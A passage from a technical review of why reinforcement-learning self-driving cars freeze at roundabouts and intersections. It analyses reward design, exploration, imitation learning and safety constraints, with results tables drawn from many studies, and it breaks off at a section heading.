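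Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every part of the reward in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-billion risk of a death costs just over one cent. If a designer also puts a price on the time of the passengers and of the drivers stuck behind them, the costs of waiting and going are in the same unit. This would at least replace the usual trial and error, which was used by all eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues.

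### Rewards designed to prevent freezing

In *Intelligent Roundabout Insertion using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Capasso, Bacchiani and Molinari (2020) penalised waiting directly. Their car receives a reward of 1 for getting through a busy roundabout and a penalty of 1 if time runs out. The crash penalty depends on an "aggressiveness" setting between 0 and 1, which takes a random value in each training episode. The penalty is 2 when aggressiveness is 0 and 0.2 when it is 1.

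At the most cautious setting, the acceptable crash risk is (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67%, ignoring some small rewards for speed and penalties for dangerous driving. Once aggressiveness exceeds about 0.56, a crash is penalized less than running out of time.

They compared the trained car with a simple rule that enters only if the nearest circulating car is at least a set distance away. The results are percentages averaged over light, medium and heavy traffic.

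| Driver | Arrived | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 25 metres | 45.6 | 0.0 | 54.4 |
| Rule, 20 metres | 73.2 | 0.2 | 26.6 |
| Rule, 15 metres | 83.1 | 1.2 | 15.7 |
| Rule, 10 metres | 78.3 | 10.0 | 11.7 |
| Learned policy | 98.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

With a shorter required gap, the rule-based car gets stuck less often but crashes more. The learned car never ran out of time and crashed about as often as the rule-based car with a 15-metre gap. The timeout penalty mainly stops the learned car from waiting forever. Under its reward, going is better than timing out even at a very high crash risk, but the car had little reason to take such a risk because a safer gap usually came along before the deadline.

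On a roundabout whose shape the car hadn't seen in training, its crash rate rose to 8.5%, while its timeout rate was only 0.3%. It mostly failed by crashing rather than waiting, as we would expect if running out of time is penalized about as much as a crash.

Capasso and colleagues also trained a car with A2C, and it learned to enter the roundabout even when traffic was in the way. In Cao and Yun's roundabout experiment, which had no timeout penalty, the A2C car froze in almost half its trips. The penalty may be one reason for the difference, but the two experiments also used different traffic, observations and actions. Capasso and colleagues didn't train a car without the penalty, so we don't know how much it contributed.

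A more precise reward term would penalise waiting only when the car ought to go. Knox and colleagues list one, by Li and Czarnecki, that penalises a car for delaying at a stop sign when it has the right of way. But circulating traffic has priority at a roundabout, so a car waiting to enter would never incur this penalty. A version for roundabouts would have to detect a safe gap, which is much harder than checking who has the right of way.

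Abouelazm and colleagues recommend looking into "reward machines", which switch between rewards as a task moves from one stage to the next. A designer could use one to apply a time penalty only once a safe gap has opened.

They also recommend rulebooks, which rank rules by priority instead of adding up weighted rewards. A rulebook could itself cause freezing if it ranked any reduction in crash risk above progress, because entering a junction nearly always adds some risk. To prevent this, the designer would have to set an acceptable level of risk, below which the rulebook would compare actions by progress.

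Reward shaping can encourage a car to move without changing which policy is best, if the designer follows one of the methods with a mathematical guarantee. The standard one gives every situation a score Φ, for example a higher one for being closer to the exit, and adds

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward at each step. If Φ is zero whenever an episode ends, the discounted payments add up to −Φ(starting situation) whatever the car does. The car gets early feedback for moving forward, but the go-or-wait threshold stays the same. Of the ten systems that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight papers discussed such a guarantee.

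Designers can also keep the same threshold and improve the car's estimate of the risk. *Optimizing roundabout management via deep reinforcement learning with safety and comfort constraints* (Nadar and Härri, 2025) adds two separate models to a PPO-trained car. One estimates how likely each approaching vehicle is to leave the roundabout, and the other predicts the time to a collision. If the nearest car will probably take the next exit, the estimated crash risk of entering drops, and entering can become the better choice under the same rewards.

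## Training that settles on standing still

A car can freeze even when driving would earn more reward, because training may settle on waiting before the car has learned to cross.

### How a car stops trying

Suppose a half-trained car crosses the roundabout in one attempt out of five and crashes in the rest. With the returns from the earlier example, 3 for a crossing and −1 for a crash, going is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 on average, and waiting is worth 0, so waiting is the better choice. If the car succeeded seven times in ten, going would average 1.8, but it can only become that good by attempting more crossings.

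Once the estimated return for going falls below the estimate for waiting, the car waits. It then makes few new attempts, so it gathers little data to correct the estimate. Waiting is a local optimum because going slightly more often, with the same poor judgment of gaps, lowers the return, although a very different policy would raise it.

DQN's random actions are supposed to keep the car from settling on standing still. Suppose the car acts at random in 5% of steps and chooses evenly among five actions. It then picks any given action at random once in 100 steps on average. If a crossing takes "faster" three times in a row and the network prefers to brake each time, the chance of choosing that sequence at random is 0.01³, or one in a million. At one decision per second, Cao and Yun's 60,000 training episodes of 13 seconds contain at most 780,000 decisions, so we would expect the sequence to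 occur less than once.

The odds are somewhat better in the simulator, because a car that has sped up keeps going unless it chooses "slower". The chance of choosing "faster" and then anything but "slower" for two steps is about one in 60,000, so this happens about a dozen times in all of training. Programs also usually begin with many more random actions, but the car drives worst then, and most of its attempts end in crashes.

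A rare success may not change the car's behaviour either. Xie and Liu point out that each experience updates DQN's estimate only for the action the car took. The policy changes only if the update is large enough to give a different action the highest estimate.

This might explain the car that stood at an empty roundabout, though nobody has checked. The roundabout empties late in the episode, when a car that sets off may no longer have time to arrive. Training would then have included many empty roundabouts but few that led to the arrival reward. And if nothing in view changes, a policy that always takes the highest-valued action keeps repeating the same action.

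### Raising the crash penalty gradually

Knox and colleagues call the problem "a conservative local optimum of not moving". They raise it as an objection to their own view that rewards should demand human-level safety.

They propose two cures: starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, and using the gradually rising crash penalty mentioned earlier.

The right weight at each stage depends on how well the car drives. If arriving is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, a car with crash probability p gains by going only if the penalty is below

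(1 − p) / p

The limit on the penalty is 1 for a car that crashes in half its attempts, 9 at a crash rate of 10%, and 99 at 1%. A designer who wants a final penalty of 9,999 would have to keep it below these limits as the car improves, and raising it too early would make the car stand still again. Once the penalty reaches its final value, the best policy is the same as if the penalty had started there. Knox and colleagues didn't test the idea.

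### Why PPO may freeze less

In Cao and Yun's roundabout study, PPO rarely froze, while DQN and A2C froze in about half their trips. No experiment has established why, so the following explanations are conjecture.

PPO's limit on each update may keep the car trying to go for longer. Suppose the policy chooses to go 30% of the time, then collects a batch full of crashes. With the common limit of 20%, PPO's objective gives no benefit for lowering that probability much below 24% before the next batch. A2C has no such limit, so one bad batch could bring the probability close to zero. But PPO's limit only slows the decline, and ten bad batches in a row would still lower the probability to about 3%.

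PPO and DQN also differ in how an arrival affects earlier decisions. PPO adds up the rewards that actually followed, so one successful crossing can directly strengthen every action that led to it. DQN passes the value back one step at a time through its own estimates. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) suggest in *CaRL* that methods like DQN may therefore struggle when a reward gives little guidance along the way, but they trained only PPO.

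PPO can get stuck too. In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train a driver called Roach in the CARLA simulator. Their baseline version, which had a standard bonus for random actions, settled into a local optimum where the car stayed still.

### Teaching a blocked car to accelerate

Roach's reward shows how training can settle on standing still, because a car that cannot yet steer scores better by staying put. On a clear road, the car earns 1 point per step at the target speed of 6 metres per second and 0 when stationary. It loses half a point for every metre it strays from the centre of its route, so a car driving at the target speed but 2 metres off centre earns nothing, the same as a car stopped at the centre. The episode ends with a penalty of 1 if the car strays more than 3.5 metres, and with a penalty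 that grows with speed if it crashes.

The car receives a penalty of 1 for being blocked, but only after it has spent 90 seconds below 0.1 metres per second. At ten steps per second, that penalty is 900 steps away when the car first stops, so a discount factor of 0.99 reduces it to about 0.0001.

The usual bonus for randomness doesn't help much, because it pulls the car towards an even mix of braking and accelerating. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues added an "exploration loss" that gives the randomness a direction. When an episode ends, it adjusts the policy's choices over the last 100 steps, which is ten seconds:

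- If the car was blocked, it pulls the policy towards accelerating, at 43% of full throttle on average.
- If the car crashed, ran a red light or ignored a stop sign, it pulls the policy towards braking by the same amount.
- If the car left its route, it encourages more varied steering.

With the exploration loss, PPO learned to drive, although the three training runs varied a lot. Replacing the bell-shaped distribution of actions with a bounded one also helped substantially, but some training runs still collapsed without the exploration loss. Training was stable with both changes.

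The exploration loss made training more reliable but didn't clearly improve the best network. In dense traffic in a new town with new weather, the best network trained without it completed 87% of its routes, compared with 83% for Roach, and the researchers don't consider the difference significant. That comparison uses the best saved network from all the runs, so it leaves out the failures that the exploration loss prevents.

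### Rewarding progress alone

Jaeger and colleagues found that increasing the mini-batch size, the number of samples averaged for each update, could make PPO stop driving under Roach's reward. When they raised it from 256 to 1,024, the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, fell from 34 to 2 out of 100.

On many routes the car didn't drive, because standing still earned good rewards for position and heading. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but hadn't learned to steer, so more training might have solved the problem. The researchers hypothesize that small batches leave some noise in the updates, which can help a policy escape a local optimum, while large batches average out that noise.

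They also saw cars that learned to wait at green lights. At a red light, the target speed under Roach's reward is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward, as much as a car driving perfectly on a clear road. CARLA's lights are red most of the time. If a light were red 80% of the time, a car that stayed there through every green would average 0.8 points per step with little risk. In many training runs, the cars eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but after training they still slowed down when approaching one.

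CaRL replaces all this with a reward for progress:

reward = percentage of the route completed in this step × penalty factors − T

The penalty factors are normally 1 and drop when the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit. A collision ends the episode and deducts 1 point (T). The car can collect at most 100 points, and it gets nothing for standing still.

Under CaRL's reward, even a bad driver scores more by driving than by staying parked. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that crashes after 50 metres gets 5 − 1 = 4 points, while a parked car gets 0. The reward would therefore fail Knox and colleagues' parked-car test, since a car that crashes halfway scores 49. But that car also misses the 50 points available on the rest of the route, so a competent driver has a strong reason to avoid crashing.

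This has much the same effect as raising the collision weight during training, except that the penalty grows with the car's skill instead of following a schedule. An unskilled car that would have completed only another 5% of the route loses about 6 points by crashing, while a skilled one at the start of the route loses about 101.

Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, call this loss of future reward a "hidden collision penalty" and consider it a flaw for small racing cars, which can drive on after a crash. In their simulations, cars trained this way still crashed in 70% to 87% of test runs, so the penalty didn't make them too cautious, though in principle it could. A serious crash usually ends a road car's trip, so for road cars the lost reward is realistic.

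With the smaller mini-batch, CaRL's reward scored 21 and Roach's scored 34. With the larger one, CaRL's scored 38. Jaeger and colleagues then increased training from 10 million to 300 million steps and used still larger batches, and their final model scored 64. It committed about a quarter as many minimum-speed infractions as Roach. Its main failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind, so freezing was evidently not a major problem, although the paper reports no freezing rate.

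Training in a second simulator, nuPlan, required a survival bonus because each simulation runs for 15 seconds even if the car arrives early. The car still scored above 90 out of 100 for route completion. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a survival bonus made freezing the best policy only when arrival ended the episode.

### Practice against copies of the same policy

Another approach is to give the car far more experience. In self-play, one policy controls all the vehicles in the simulation and learns from what happens to each of them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used self-play in 2025 to build Gigaflow, which *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as training a single policy with PPO across many traffic scenes at once.

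*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), which trains up to 64 cars per scene in a similar way, reports that the cars behave randomly at first and crash often. This early stage seems likely to cause freezing, but with enough experience, agents should still try rare sequences of actions many times. A sequence with a chance of one in a million should come up about a thousand times in a billion steps.

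The other cars also become more competent as the policy improves, which *TerraZero* (2026) calls an automatic curriculum. A learner at a junction therefore encounters a range of behaviour instead of one fixed rule. This may help it find ways to cross successfully, but I know of no self-play experiment that isolates the effect on freezing.

Training has to scale in variety as well as time. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), cars trained on 10 maps without human data collided in 47% of tests among rule-based traffic, while those trained on 50,000 maps collided in 7.6%.

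Self-play can also produce the opposite of freezing. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) applied Gigaflow's ideas to a map of Tartu, Estonia, with less success. The cars drove through specially constructed intersections without colliding, but they ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. A policy trained with copies of itself may drive as if other vehicles will make room the way those copies did.

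### Starting from demonstrations

Knox and colleagues' other remedy, a good starting policy, has some support from a highway-driving experiment. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) put the ego vehicle behind two slow cars in neighbouring lanes. To pass them, it had to slow down further, drop back and change lanes, losing reward before it gained any.

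The car was trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. In every test, it stayed behind the slow traffic and had no collisions.

They then added 200 episodes of driving by a simple rule that could escape. These made up 60% of the training samples at first and none after 1,000 episodes. A temporary penalty also discouraged the policy from straying too far from the rule. The new car escaped in every test, again without collisions, and earned an average return of 44.9, compared with 24.7 for the rule and 21.3 for the unguided car.

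The unguided car's actions stayed random for longer, but nothing led it to string the right ones together, the same difficulty as in the one-in-a-million example. The penalty alone didn't help, while the demonstrations alone produced a car that always escaped but collided in 5% of tests. The experiment involved slow driving, not standing still, and nobody seems to have repeated it at a junction.

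Behaviour cloning skips trial and error and trains a network purely to copy recorded driving. The car then has no early crashes to learn the wrong lesson from, but it can learn to stand still in another way. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) named this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*.

In the recordings, a stationary car usually stays stationary in the next frame. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second, and the driver presses the accelerator only in the last three frames. A network that always predicts "no throttle" at zero speed is right in 297 of the 300 frames, so it can score well without using the light's color. On the road, it stops for good reason and then can't start again, because it predicts "no throttle" whenever its speed is zero.

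Codevilla and colleagues trained their networks in CARLA on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of driving. The driver was a program with full knowledge of the simulation, but the same problem could arise with human recordings. They counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still for at least 8 seconds before time ran out, without any sign of using the throttle. More hours of ordinary driving mostly add examples of stopped cars staying stopped, and the share of inertia failures rose with the amount of data.

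To fix this, they trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the camera image. The network then has to pick up visual clues such as a green light or free space ahead, so it depends less on the speed reading. In a new town with new weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. These rates count every kind of failure, not only freezing, and the researchers still saw some cars stuck from inertia.

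The large gain on empty roads fits a later finding in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023). Moving traffic can release a stuck car because the changing scene prompts a different action, which nothing on an empty road does. In that paper, training the network explicitly to predict whether the car should stop or go greatly reduced the problem but left a few failures, including some at traffic lights.

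Chance also affects whether a network learns to stop unnecessarily. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in the random seed used for training. One tended to run into other vehicles, while the other crashed less but timed out more, often stopping when there was no danger.

### Is the reward or the learning at fault?

If we knew the best possible policy for a task, we could tell these causes apart. If that policy freezes, that points to a problem with the reward. If it drives but the trained car freezes, the learning has failed.

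Xie and Liu come close to this at their simulated intersection. For each of 4,500 starting situations, they used an evolutionary method to search for the best sequence of accelerations, improving 8,000 candidates over 500 rounds. The search took about six minutes per situation, which is far too slow for driving but good enough for a reference. None of the resulting drives had a collision.

They then trained four algorithms with the same reward and similar networks, and measured how far each one's average return fell short of the reference.

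| Algorithm | How it values an action | Tries every action in a situation | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCPI | Simulates the rest of the drive | Yes | 0.55 |
| D-DDPG | Relies on a network's estimate | No | 9.92 |
| DQN | Relies on a network's estimate | No | 18.40 |
| FVI | Simulates one step, then relies on a network's estimate | Yes | 20.98 |

RCPI nearly matched the reference, so the reward was learnable. Xie and Liu attribute the other methods' shortfalls to errors in the networks' estimates, which feed into the next round of training and accumulate. FVI's result supports this explanation, because FVI tried every action, as RCPI did, and still did worst. Better exploration alone therefore wouldn't have eliminated the shortfalls in this task. To reach its accuracy, however, RCPI used more than 200 times as many simulated steps as DQN, and it needs a model that can predict the traffic.

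Most of DQN's shortfall here probably didn't come from permanent freezing. A stationary car loses 6 points per step, or about 330 points over a full episode after discounting. Since the average shortfall was 18 points, the car could have stayed frozen for the full episode on only a small share of trips.

That deduction also makes the task a poor model of Cao and Yun's roundabout, where the published rewards did not penalize a stationary car. Xie and Liu didn't test PPO or A2C either.

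Nobody has computed the best policy for Cao and Yun's roundabout, but their attention car is a rough substitute. Using the returns from the earlier example, it averages about 2.4 points per trip, while a car that stays at the entry gets 0. If the cars received the rewards as published, the plain DQN car froze because it learned badly. If the simulator rescaled the rewards, waiting may have been worth nearly as much as driving. Running a search like Xie and Liu's on the original code could show which explanation is right.

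## Safety constraints that hold the car in place

To prevent crashes, many designers supplement the reward with a safety constraint, a separate limit on danger. According to *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), such methods often produce conservative policies that sacrifice performance to satisfy the constraint. If the constraint is strict and the car judges gaps badly, standing still may be the only way to stay within the limit.

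### A limit on expected danger

In constrained reinforcement learning, the car receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. The cost measures danger, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, training looks for the policy that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. Enough reward can outweigh a crash penalty, but no amount of reward makes up for exceeding the limit.

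The limit applies to an average over many episodes, and a car can lower that average by going less often. Suppose a crash costs 1, the limit is 0.01, and the car crashes in 10% of the crossings it attempts. Until its judgment improves, it can attempt only one crossing in ten. If q is the share of attempts that end in a crash, and q is above d, the lowest freezing rate that satisfies the limit is

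f = 1 − d/q

This is 90% in the example, but it falls to 50% if the car crashes in 2% of its attempts and to zero if it crashes in 1%. A car that freezes for this reason may have learned the best policy available to it.

Most of these methods enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works like an adjustable price on danger. Training maximises

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

and regularly updates the price:

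λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

The crash penalty rises while the car exceeds the safety limit and falls once the car is below it, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance. The step size α sets how fast the penalty changes.

The multiplier λ can fall far more slowly than it rose. *BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost of 50 for a collision, a cost limit of 0.1 and a step size of 0.035. If the car hit a cyclist in 20% of episodes, the expected cost would be 10 and λ would rise by about 0.35 per update. If the car then stopped and hit nobody, λ would fall by only 0.0035 per update. Undoing a single increase would take about a hundred updates, and the whole training run has 20. These figures are calculated from the paper's settings, not observed in its experiments, but they show how a car could stop early in training and stay stopped.

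### When braking is the only action left

Leng and colleagues limit the risk of each action because a limit on average risk can still allow individual dangerous actions. A network called a safe critic estimates the future cost of an action, and the estimate should not exceed 0.05.

The program calculates the cost by predicting that every other vehicle will keep its speed and rate of turn. It checks whether the vehicles' predicted outlines overlap after enlarging them by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 to allow for error. A 5-metre car merging into a 12-metre gap has 7 metres to spare. At a factor of 1.5, the gap shrinks to 9.5 metres and the merging car grows to 7.5 metres, so only 2 metres remain.

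Two networks estimate the risk, and the program uses the higher estimate. If they give 0.03 and 0.06, it treats the action as too risky, although the average would be within the limit. Leng and colleagues accept that this may overstate the risk, because they consider an underestimate more dangerous. The higher estimate is also used in training, so an overestimate for one situation can raise the estimates for the situations that lead up to it.

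These margins do not penalize a stationary car, even if another vehicle is about to hit it, because the cost of a predicted overlap is proportional to the ego vehicle's speed.

When an action exceeds the limit, the program adjusts the acceleration and steering in up to 50 small steps, staying close to the original action. If the adjusted action is still too risky, the car carries it out anyway. The correction can therefore shift the action towards braking, but it doesn't force the car to stop.

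Some safety constraints can hold the car in place. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) removes every action that a prediction rates as unsafe, including some that are safe, to leave a margin for uncertainty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the car brakes hard if no acceptable action remains. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) sets a limit on uncertainty and stops the car at the intersection if the possible returns from going vary too much. In one example, another driver's unclear intention raised the variance to 12, so any limit below 12 would have stopped the car.

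A braking fallback doesn't have to freeze the car, however. In the tests with probabilistic guarantees, a policy that chose at random among the permitted actions took 76 to 87 time steps on average to reach its goal. A trained policy with the same restrictions took 17 to 28, and neither had a collision. The restrictions kept the trained policy from ever receiving the collision penalty, so its reward depended only on arriving sooner. But the average times may leave out trips in which the car never reached its goal.

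### Five algorithms on three manoeuvres

Leng and colleagues compared five algorithms on left turns, straight crossings and right turns:

- CPO (constrained policy optimisation) chooses updates that should keep the expected cost below the limit.
- PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic) have no constraint, but they receive an extra penalty for coming within half a metre of another vehicle.
- SAC-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to SAC.
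- ARSAC, their own method, combines SAC with a multiplier, the correction of risky actions and an attention network.

The table gives collision and freezing rates in percent.

| Algorithm | Left: collisions | Left: frozen | Straight: collisions | Straight: frozen | Right: collisions | Right: frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 38.4 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 0.4 |
| PPO | 31.4 | 0.0 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 0.8 |
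| SAC | 17.6 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| SAC-Lag | 17.4 | 2.2 | 11.6 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| ARSAC | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Among the first four algorithms, those with fewer collisions froze at least as often on every manoeuvre. The increase in freezing was small, though. On left turns, SAC-Lag had 21 percentage points fewer collisions than CPO and 2.2 points more freezing, so the extra freezing offset only about a tenth of the reduction in collisions.

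ARSAC was an exception, as it crashed least on every manoeuvre and also froze less than SAC and SAC-Lag. CPO crashed most even though it is a constrained method, so training with a constraint doesn't guarantee a cautious car.

The reward probably kept freezing low for all five. At every step, it subtracts an amount that grows with the square of the distance still to go, so waiting lowers the total reward. The same constraints might cause more freezing under a reward that penalizes waiting less.

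### Separating risk correction from attention

Leng and colleagues also trained versions of their method without risk correction, without attention and without either. (Plain SAC here lacks the extra penalty for close approaches, so its results differ from those above.)

| Version | Left: collisions | Left: frozen | Straight: collisions | Straight: frozen | Right: collisions | Right: frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
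| Plain SAC | 20.4 | 0.4 | 14.6 | 2.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| Risk correction only | 13.2 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Attention only | 4.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Both | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

On left turns, risk correction reduced collisions but increased freezing, from 0.4% to 2.6% without attention and from 0.0% to 1.4% with it. With attention, collisions fell by 2 points but arrivals rose by only 0.6, because the increase in freezing offset most of the gain. On the other two manoeuvres, risk correction reduced collisions without increasing freezing, and without attention it reduced freezing slightly. A left turn crosses oncoming traffic, which may be why the correction blocked more moves there.

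Attention reduced collisions in all six comparisons and never increased freezing. Attention alone also prevented far more crashes on left turns than risk correction did.

These freezing rates are small. In 500 test trips per manoeuvre, frozen trips on left turns rose from 2 to 13 in one comparison and from 0 to 7 in another. Chance in the test traffic alone would produce increases that large less than one time in 50, but chance in training is harder to rule out. The text reports five training runs per algorithm, while the captions of the training curves report three. Even if every run with risk correction froze more than every run without it, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20 with three runs each, or one time in 252 with five.

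Leng and colleagues don't publish the separate runs, and the spreads they report are puzzling. Plain SAC's freezing rate on left turns has a spread of 0.0, although chance should make it vary by about 0.3 points between tests of 500 trips. The increase on left turns is therefore plausible but not established. They also didn't test the enlarged outlines and the choice of the higher estimate separately, so we can't tell which part of the method caused any increase.

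### A controller that brakes to zero

Rahmani and colleagues combined a PPO policy, which chooses the car's target speed, with a model-predictive controller, which handles steering and acceleration. Ten times a second, the controller plans the car's motion 16 steps ahead and carries out the first step.

A safety rule can override that speed. It predicts other vehicles' paths by assuming constant velocity and finds where they cross the car's planned path. If the time to a crossing point is too short, the target speed falls steadily to zero. As printed, the formula measures when the car will reach that point but doesn't check whether the other vehicle will be there at the same time, so the rule could stop the car for a vehicle that would already have passed.

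They compared this combination with the controller alone and PPO alone in 1,000 episodes at each of three traffic levels. "Other" covers timeouts and cars that left the road, and all figures are percentages.

| Traffic | Method | Success | Collisions | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Combined | 94.8 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Light | Controller alone | 89.4 | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Light | PPO alone | 83.4 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
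| Moderate | Combined | 82.6 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| Moderate | Controller alone | 77.6 | 22.3 | 0.1 |
| Moderate | PPO alone | 73.8 | 26.1 | 0.1 |
| Heavy | Combined | 67.3 | 32.2 | 0.5 |
| Heavy | Controller alone | 62.8 | 36.4 | 0.8 |
| Heavy | PPO alone | 53.3 | 42.1 | 4.6 |

Rahmani and colleagues write that the controller alone tended either to react too conservatively, which led to timeouts, or to misjudge other vehicles' timing. Their results support only the second claim. In 3,000 episodes, the controller alone had 692 collisions and at most 10 timeouts, or 0.3%. The combined system, which learned to choose the speed, had 546 collisions and at most 7 timeouts. This learning prevented many crashes, but there was almost no freezing even without it.

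The controller alone may still have driven slowly without reaching the 13-second limit. The paper doesn't give crossing times, which would show whether it did. The heavy traffic was also deliberately difficult, since the other vehicles didn't avoid collisions and the ego vehicle couldn't have avoided every collision.

The reward gave the combined system little incentive to stand still. Before any penalty for being close to other vehicles, a stationary car in the middle of its lane earned 0.5 per step, while a car at full speed earned 2.0.

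### When the planner finds no path

The planner in *Act Better by Timing* comes closer to literal freezing. When it finds no feasible path, it looks for a way to slow gradually to a stop, and if that fails too, it brakes hard. The researchers call the resulting long stops "action freezing".

Their remedy leaves the planner in place as a cautious fallback and adds two learned policies. One proposes an acceleration, and the other estimates how many steps from now, T, would be the best time to have it fully in effect. The car then uses a mixture of the two systems:

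action = β × learned action + (1 − β) × planner's action

If T is 1, β is 1 and the car follows the learned policy. At T = 2 the policy and the planner count equally, and for longer delays β drops towards zero, so the planner takes over. The car is therefore cautious when it's a poor moment to go, but it can still go a second later.

At the roundabout, this raised the success rate from the planner's 79.7% to 91.2% and cut the average crossing time from 27.3 to 16.1 seconds. At the intersection, it was also faster than the planner but succeeded slightly less often. The study doesn't report a freezing rate, so the shorter crossing times are only indirect evidence that the long stops became rarer.

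The failures show that falling back on caution isn't always safe. In the last second before a collision, the planner's share of the action averaged 86% at the intersection and 87% at the roundabout. In one of these crashes, the planner had assumed that a car waiting at a stop line would stay there, and it braked too late when that car set off.

### Completion rates in newer work

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) tested five constrained methods in a driving simulator with a 60-second limit. Their results are unusually informative because the study reports timeouts separately. The table shows collisions and timeouts in 2,000 test runs per scenario.

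| Method | Overtaking: collisions | Overtaking: timeouts | Intersection: collisions | Intersection: timeouts | T-junction: collisions | T-junction: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 331 | 0 | 183 | 0 | 195 | 0 |
| SACLag | 194 | 2 | 33 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| CAL | 186 | 1 | 23 | 1 | 36 | 17 |
| ORAC | 97 | 887 | 18 | 12 | 28 | 86 |
| COX-Q (their method) | 99 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 21 | 5 |

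At the T-junction, the first four methods showed the same trade-off as in Leng and colleagues' tests, with timeouts rising from 0 to 86 as collisions fell. COX-Q was again the exception, with the fewest collisions and only 5 timeouts.

ORAC and COX-Q differ here only in how they try out new actions during training. ORAC shifts an action towards both higher estimated reward and lower estimated cost. When these aims conflict, as when accelerating brings more reward but also more risk, one can outweigh the other. COX-Q looks for a change that worsens neither, which is often possible because the agent controls steering as well as acceleration. Li and colleagues credit this approach for COX-Q's fewer timeouts.

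Each method was trained only once, so the ORAC car's 887 timeouts in overtaking runs may be due to chance in training. In Cao and Yun's experiment, one of five networks apparently froze far more than the others. The ORAC car also may not have been standing still, because a car that stays behind slow traffic for too long times out too.

Lian and colleagues studied a car that must satisfy several constraints at once. In their simulated crossing, a cyclist runs a red light while one vehicle follows a metre behind the ego vehicle and another drives alongside. Braking protects the cyclist but risks a rear-end collision. Training can push the policy towards braking for one constraint and away from it for another. These pushes can cancel out, which the researchers say leads to "policy paralysis" or wavering. Their method gives more weight to whichever constraint matters most at the moment.

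The new method crashed in 9% of trips, compared with 23% for PPO with ordinary Lagrange multipliers and 34% for CPO. The published success rates for the three manoeuvres are consistent with it reaching its destination in the other 91%, so it apparently never froze.

CPO may have frozen often without the results showing it. Its collision and arrival percentages match 24 collisions and 46 arrivals in 70 trips, but the paper specifies 100 test episodes. The test program most likely left out unfinished trips, which would mean that CPO failed to finish about 30% of the episodes. CPO also had the lowest average speed of all the methods, which is consistent with frequent freezing but doesn't prove it.

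### Do fewer crashes have to mean more freezing?

If a car's ability to judge gaps stays the same, a stricter safety limit usually makes it reject more gaps, including some safe ones. Similarly, Capasso and colleagues' rule-based cars timed out more often when they required a longer gap.

A car that can tell safe gaps from dangerous ones more accurately can reduce both collisions and freezing, though it won't necessarily do so. The clearest evidence that both can fall is Leng and colleagues' comparison of versions with and without attention, under the same reward and in the same traffic. The main counterexample is Cao and Yun's intersection, where attention reduced collisions but increased freezing, although wrecks may account for part of the increase.

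A stronger test would be to train cars with and without attention at several risk limits and plot freezing against collisions for each. If perception is what matters, the cars with attention should freeze less at any given collision rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* similarly compares policies with and without safety restrictions, but it measures the time to reach the goal rather than freezing.

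## Why a stalled vehicle is a safety and reliability failure

A frozen car can seem less dangerous than a moving one because it can't run anyone over, and because stopping is the usual fallback when an automated car has a problem it can't solve.

Cao and Yun seem inconsistent about whether freezing is dangerous. When defining their metrics, they call a frozen car a serious hazard that could set off a series of rear-end collisions. But when discussing the roundabout results, they write that the high freezing rate "does not indeed contribute to safety concerns". They may mean that freezing is harmless, or only that a low collision rate doesn't indicate safe driving if the car achieved it by freezing. The second reading better fits the paper, which uses the freezing rate as one of its safety metrics.

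The simulation couldn't have shown whether a stalled car endangers or delays others. Its other cars brake by formula when something is in front of them, its drivers are never distracted, and no ambulance needs to get through. Each episode also ends after 13 seconds, so a frozen car delays almost no other traffic.

### The minimal risk condition

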